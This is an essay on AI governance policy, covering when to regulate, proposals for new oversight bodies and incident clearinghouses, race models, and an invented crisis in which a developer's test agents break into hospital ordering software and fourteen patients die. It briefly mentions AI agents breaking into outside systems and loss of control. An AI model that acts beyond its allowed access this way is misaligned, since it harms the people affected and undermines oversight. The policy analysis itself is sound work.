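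*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) points out that states and developers also hold different kinds of power. States control markets, infrastructure and supplies such as advanced chips. A few companies decide which frontier models to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. State power depends on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models, and the Trump administration declined to enforce them.

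Investigators of an AI accident would need the developer to explain what its model had done, and the developer would have reasons to leave things out. Tunisia's drafters didn't depend on the old regime in this way, since they already knew how elections work. Nagar and Eaves (2026) warn in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* that the technical information governments receive can be months or years behind the frontier.

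A rule that sets a fixed computing threshold could also be out of date within months. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over 180 days, the slower rate would cut the requirement by 42 per cent and the faster one by 87 per cent.

Companies can threaten to move to a country with weaker rules, but lobbying is probably the bigger problem. The threat to move has limits for the largest developers because the United States and China hold over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance, according to Nagar and Eaves, and a company that moves its head office still wants customers in the country it left.

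### Acting early or waiting

In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators can easily change a technology's course early in its life, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on the technology, which makes its course hard to change.

In *Regulating AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Callander (2025) adds politics to this problem. Regulators learn about AI mostly by watching people use it, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry more money, more employees in more electoral districts and perhaps more public sympathy, which can all help it block new rules. His example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle.

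Callander gives no numbers, but an invented example shows the trade-off between learning more and acting before the industry can block a rule. Suppose a government has a 20 per cent chance of choosing the right rule today, and that chance rises by 15 percentage points a year as it learns. Its chance of getting a rule past the industry starts at 90 per cent and falls by 15 points a year. If the two chances are independent, the government has an 18 per cent chance of passing the right rule now, 30 per cent after two years and 14 per cent after five.

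A serious accident would change this calculation. If an accident in the fourth year raised the chance of passing a rule from 30 to 80 per cent, the overall chance that year would rise from 24 to 64 per cent. A government with only one attempt would do better to wait for the fourth year than to act in the second if it thought such an accident was more than 15 per cent likely. But this ignores the harm that people would suffer in the meantime, including from the accident.

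Some of that harm may be permanent. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI. In his own judgement, five of them are almost impossible to reverse, including the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few can run it, and nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy. He considers companies' political influence reversible, whereas Callander expects it to become harder to overcome every year.

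One argument for waiting is that early campaigns can make later ones harder. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates asked for too much after ChatGPT's release. Some policymakers came to overestimate how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and the advocates lost credibility when evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. Companies could see the costs of regulation immediately, while the benefits lay in the future. The fight over California's 2024 bill also left behind opponents who now know each other and have their arguments ready.

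A premature rule can also do damage if it passes. Wallsten (2026) warns in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that money and talent may organise around a bad rule and make it harder to correct. Callander describes a similar danger when the first successful companies lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Later companies then copy that technology to avoid a political fight, and better approaches go untested.

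Barnett admits he can't say when it will be too late to act, and Leicht concedes that his argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first. Leicht wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so his objection to regulating hypothetical harms is now somewhat weaker.

Barnett and Leicht differ less in their practical advice than in their arguments. Barnett recommends tracking chips, requiring developers to report capabilities and accidents, and preparing the diplomacy for a later agreement, none of which would stop AI development. Leicht would have used the first opening to build and protect expert institutions, then relied on their credibility at the next one. Such institutions also need a government willing to use them. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI specialists, very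 few of whom worked in industry, and found broad agreement that durable AI regulation would depend more on enforcement than on technical detail.

### Proposals for new bodies

Callander suggests creating a new agency dedicated to AI, because an existing one may already be close to the industry. If legislators don't create one, he says they should state clearly which existing agency is in charge, so that companies can't seek out the friendliest. He asks how different finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. But the Bureau's record since 2025 suggests that a hostile director can stop most of a dedicated agency's work within months.

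Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposes putting expertise entirely outside government, in an institute of about 14 resident scholars well away from the capital. AI companies could provide its $250 million endowment, which would need to yield 4.8 per cent a year to cover a budget of about $12 million. Donors would get no board seats or veto and could not take the money back. The scholars would assess whether companies' safety policies affect what the companies do and, after a failure, publish an account of the facts that all sides could use.

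His design is a response to what happened to earlier bodies. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though the institute had outside funding. He also treats the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as a sign of decline. But Nagar and Eaves call the renamed body the world's leading institution for AI testing, so the new name alone is weak evidence of decline.

The scholars would have no access to companies' models, so they wouldn't depend on companies' goodwill. Wallsten notes that the strategists who developed nuclear deterrence theory didn't need enriched uranium. Working without access is reasonable for research on incentives and competition, but not for an accident investigation, where the most important evidence is in the developer's logs. Wallsten accepts that the whole idea may be mistaken, and says the founders should redesign or abandon the institute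 if it has influenced no decision after five years.

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* instead proposes spreading authority so widely that one hostile office can't stop everything. The idea of failing gracefully comes from engineering, where a plane should still be able to land after losing an engine. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, would work this way. An employee who complained of retaliation could go to federal court if the Labor Department hadn't decided the case within 180 days. A hostile department could still rush out a poor decision before the deadline, but it would have to put its position on record.

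Asterisk also proposes giving Congress its own technical advisers again. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A more ambitious idea is a federal network of technical experts for state attorneys general, based at the Federal Trade Commission. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, though, the president can dismiss the commissioners at will, so the network would depend on the executive branch, which it was supposed to work without. It might be better for the states to run the network themselves. Asterisk admits that spreading authority also slows down good governments.

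### Early warning and response

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from banking regulation to design a system that could react within hours, which neither an institute nor a court can do. Developers, independent researchers and government testers would report dangerous capabilities or security failures to a public clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to one of four expert groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and model theft. Each group would already have a response plan. If the same method of bypassing safeguards worked at two companies, the clearinghouse would see the pattern before either company could.

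The proposal also scores each model on how much damage it could do:

effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry. Suppose a model took 10²⁶ operations to train and is rated 0.8 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach. Multiplying the three numbers gives a score of 8 × 10²⁴. If the developer connects the model to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, its score becomes five times as high without any new training. A higher score would bring stricter controls, such as network isolation and outside audits.

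Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to testers with better access. Under the proposal's placeholder weights, 1,000 hours of questioning a model from outside count as 200, while 300 hours with full access to its internals count as 300, if the testers are equally independent. Developers would have an incentive to improve their scores without making their models safer, as banks have done with their own risk measures. If a dangerous model spreads, no institution can step in the way a central bank lends money to stop a panic.

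Mehta would begin with a voluntary pilot because neither of the American agencies he suggests as hosts can legally require reports. A public clearinghouse would also have to decide which reports to investigate first. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests prioritizing types of incident that are spreading quickly or have become common and still have no remedy. That rule would help with problems such as fraud but would work poorly for loss of control, because a type of accident that has happened only once would get little more than passive monitoring.

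### Would an accident change anything?

Developers might keep racing even after a frightening accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts winner and loser equally. Suppose, for example, that winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that lowers each company's payoff by 200. The expected payoffs are 80 for the winner and minus 20 for the loser, a gap of 100. If an accident convinces both companies that a disaster would lower their payoffs by 600 instead, the expected payoffs fall to 40 and minus 60. The gap is still 100, so both have as much reason to race as before.

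Liability can change this. If the law made the winner pay another 1,200 for a disaster it caused, its expected payoff would fall by 120 and losing would become the better outcome. The threat works only if the company could pay and a court could force it to. A company whose system causes an accident may also lose customers and staff, so the model probably understates how much an accident would matter to that company. The model may still be accurate for the company's rivals, which may think their own systems are safer and speed up.

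*The Option Space*, a newsletter, treats the release of ChatGPT as a mild early warning that led to new safety institutes and changes to the EU AI Act, but not to any binding international agreement. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that an event must come early enough and make a strong enough impression to produce an effective response, and that there may be no such event. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* with three researchers suggests that loss of control would probably develop gradually rather than overnight. Governments that wait for an obvious signal could miss a series of smaller ones.

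### An invented scenario

The country, company and events in this scenario are fictional. In a federal republic with a two-chamber legislature, a frontier developer called Northlight is testing AI agents on its internal network. Some of the agents get into the software that 19 hospitals use to order blood and medicines, and the hospitals can't use it for three days. Fourteen patients die. Northlight blames a supplier until one of its own employees gives the logs to a newspaper.

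Eleven days after the accident, the legislature passes an act that creates an authority of seven experts with a 180-day mandate. The authority can inspect any frontier developer and suspend a model for 14 days at a time.

| Day of the mandate | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Developers must preserve their records |
| 5 | The seven members start work |
| 45 | The authority publishes the facts of the accident |
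| 110 | It sends the legislature a final report and a draft bill |
| 150 | Committees finish their amendments |
| 165 | Both chambers must vote to adopt the bill, amend it or end the project |
| 180 | All emergency powers end |

The legislature could act in 11 days because a committee had drafted the act a year earlier. The draft contained no computing threshold, so the authority can set one and lower it as algorithms improve. The committee had also kept a list of vetted experts and run an exercise with hospitals and developers. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that such exercises could draw on the accident scenarios developers work out in their own safety analyses.

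Governments have begun some emergency planning for AI. China divides emergency response into four phases, from prevention to recovery, and a Chinese standards committee has applied the same framework to AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still lists the design of a suitable emergency plan as an open research question. Early results in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggest that existing agencies could handle parts of a biological or cyber emergency but are much less prepared for a loss of control over AI. Those results cover only 13 of the 65 government capabilities in the study.

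Government and opposition leaders each choose two of the authority's members, and the national academy of sciences chooses three. Members must sell any shares in AI companies. For two years after they leave, they can't work for a developer or for the permanent body they recommend, so they have no reason to design good jobs for themselves. These rules will put off some of the best candidates. Staff can move to the permanent body, which will need their knowledge. In the United States, binding orders would probably have to come from an official whom the president can dismiss, because of *Slaughter*.

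The authority's staff examine Northlight's model on the company's premises, with full access to its internals. Taking a copy away would be more convenient, but it would give thieves another target. The authority orders Northlight to stop running the model and monitors the company's computers to check that it complies. It doesn't order Northlight to delete the model, because nobody could confirm that every copy was gone.

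The act pays for 240 days of work in advance, so no minister can cut off the money during the investigation. A levy on large developers would fund a permanent body. The tax office would collect the levy automatically, so the body's funding would not depend on its director requesting it, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's does.

Developers have no vote, but they can correct factual errors in draft findings and lend the authority engineers, who do not work on cases involving their employers. Mehta warns that heavy compliance costs can protect large companies from competition, so small developers only have to report accidents. The authority hears developers separately because Callander expects rival companies to reveal more when they lobby against one another than when they lobby together.

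On day 165 the legislature amends and passes the bill. The law creates a permanent inspectorate and makes developers liable for damage by agents they use internally, but it drops the power to suspend models. The authority hands its evidence to the national auditor, and its staff stay under contract until day 240 so that the inspectorate can hire from among them before they leave. If the chambers had not voted, the duty to report accidents would have continued for another year and everything else would have ended. This default preserves the least intrusive rule but gives opponents of the inspectorate a reason to delay.

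### If the legislature loses interest

The same authority could disappear. Suppose a large bank fails on day 90. By then the hospitals' software is working again, and the committees turn to the bank. On day 150 the authority's members are still arguing over their report. Developers remind legislators how many people work at their data centres, while the families of the 14 patients live in different towns and have no organisation. Party leaders change the rules to cancel the vote, which a legislature can usually do, and the authority ends on day 180, much as Bangladesh's court secretariat did. Chatham House lists a new crisis among the events that commonly end an opportunity for reform.

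The legislature would have been more likely to keep the authority if other people had needed it by then. Wallsten, drawing on research into lasting institutions, recommends starting with a narrow, useful service that others build into their routines. Here, that could be a security check that hospital insurers accept, or a weekly list of newly discovered weaknesses in AI agents. This work would take staff away from the Northlight investigation, but insurers might need more than six months to change their policies, so the authority should start it in the first weeks, before it knows whether the legislature will keep it.

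### If the emergency never ends

In another version, a second developer's agents disrupt a port on day 160. The damage is minor, but the government requests and gets a 180-day extension, then asks for more. By the second year, ministers are threatening to suspend the models of a developer that refuses a military contract, and the intelligence service is using accident reports to learn what companies' systems can do.

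Governments can have motives to use their powers against AI developers. Asterisk reports that the US Defense Department tried to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Mehta warns that a hostile government could inherit a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily.

It is easy to underestimate how likely repeated extensions are. The emergency powers need three extensions to last almost two years. If each has an 80 per cent chance of passing, there is about a 51 per cent chance that all three will pass. If requiring a two-thirds majority lowered each chance to 50 per cent, the chance of all three passing would fall to about 13 per cent.

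Limits on the information would also help. Mehta would keep model weights and user data out of the reports, punish officials who used them for other purposes, and let companies challenge decisions in court. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that citizens and civil society groups should have timely access to AI systems that could help them detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

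Northlight could use the same protections to delay a justified order. The legislature could limit this problem by requiring a two-thirds vote only to extend the power to suspend models, and letting inspections continue with an ordinary majority.
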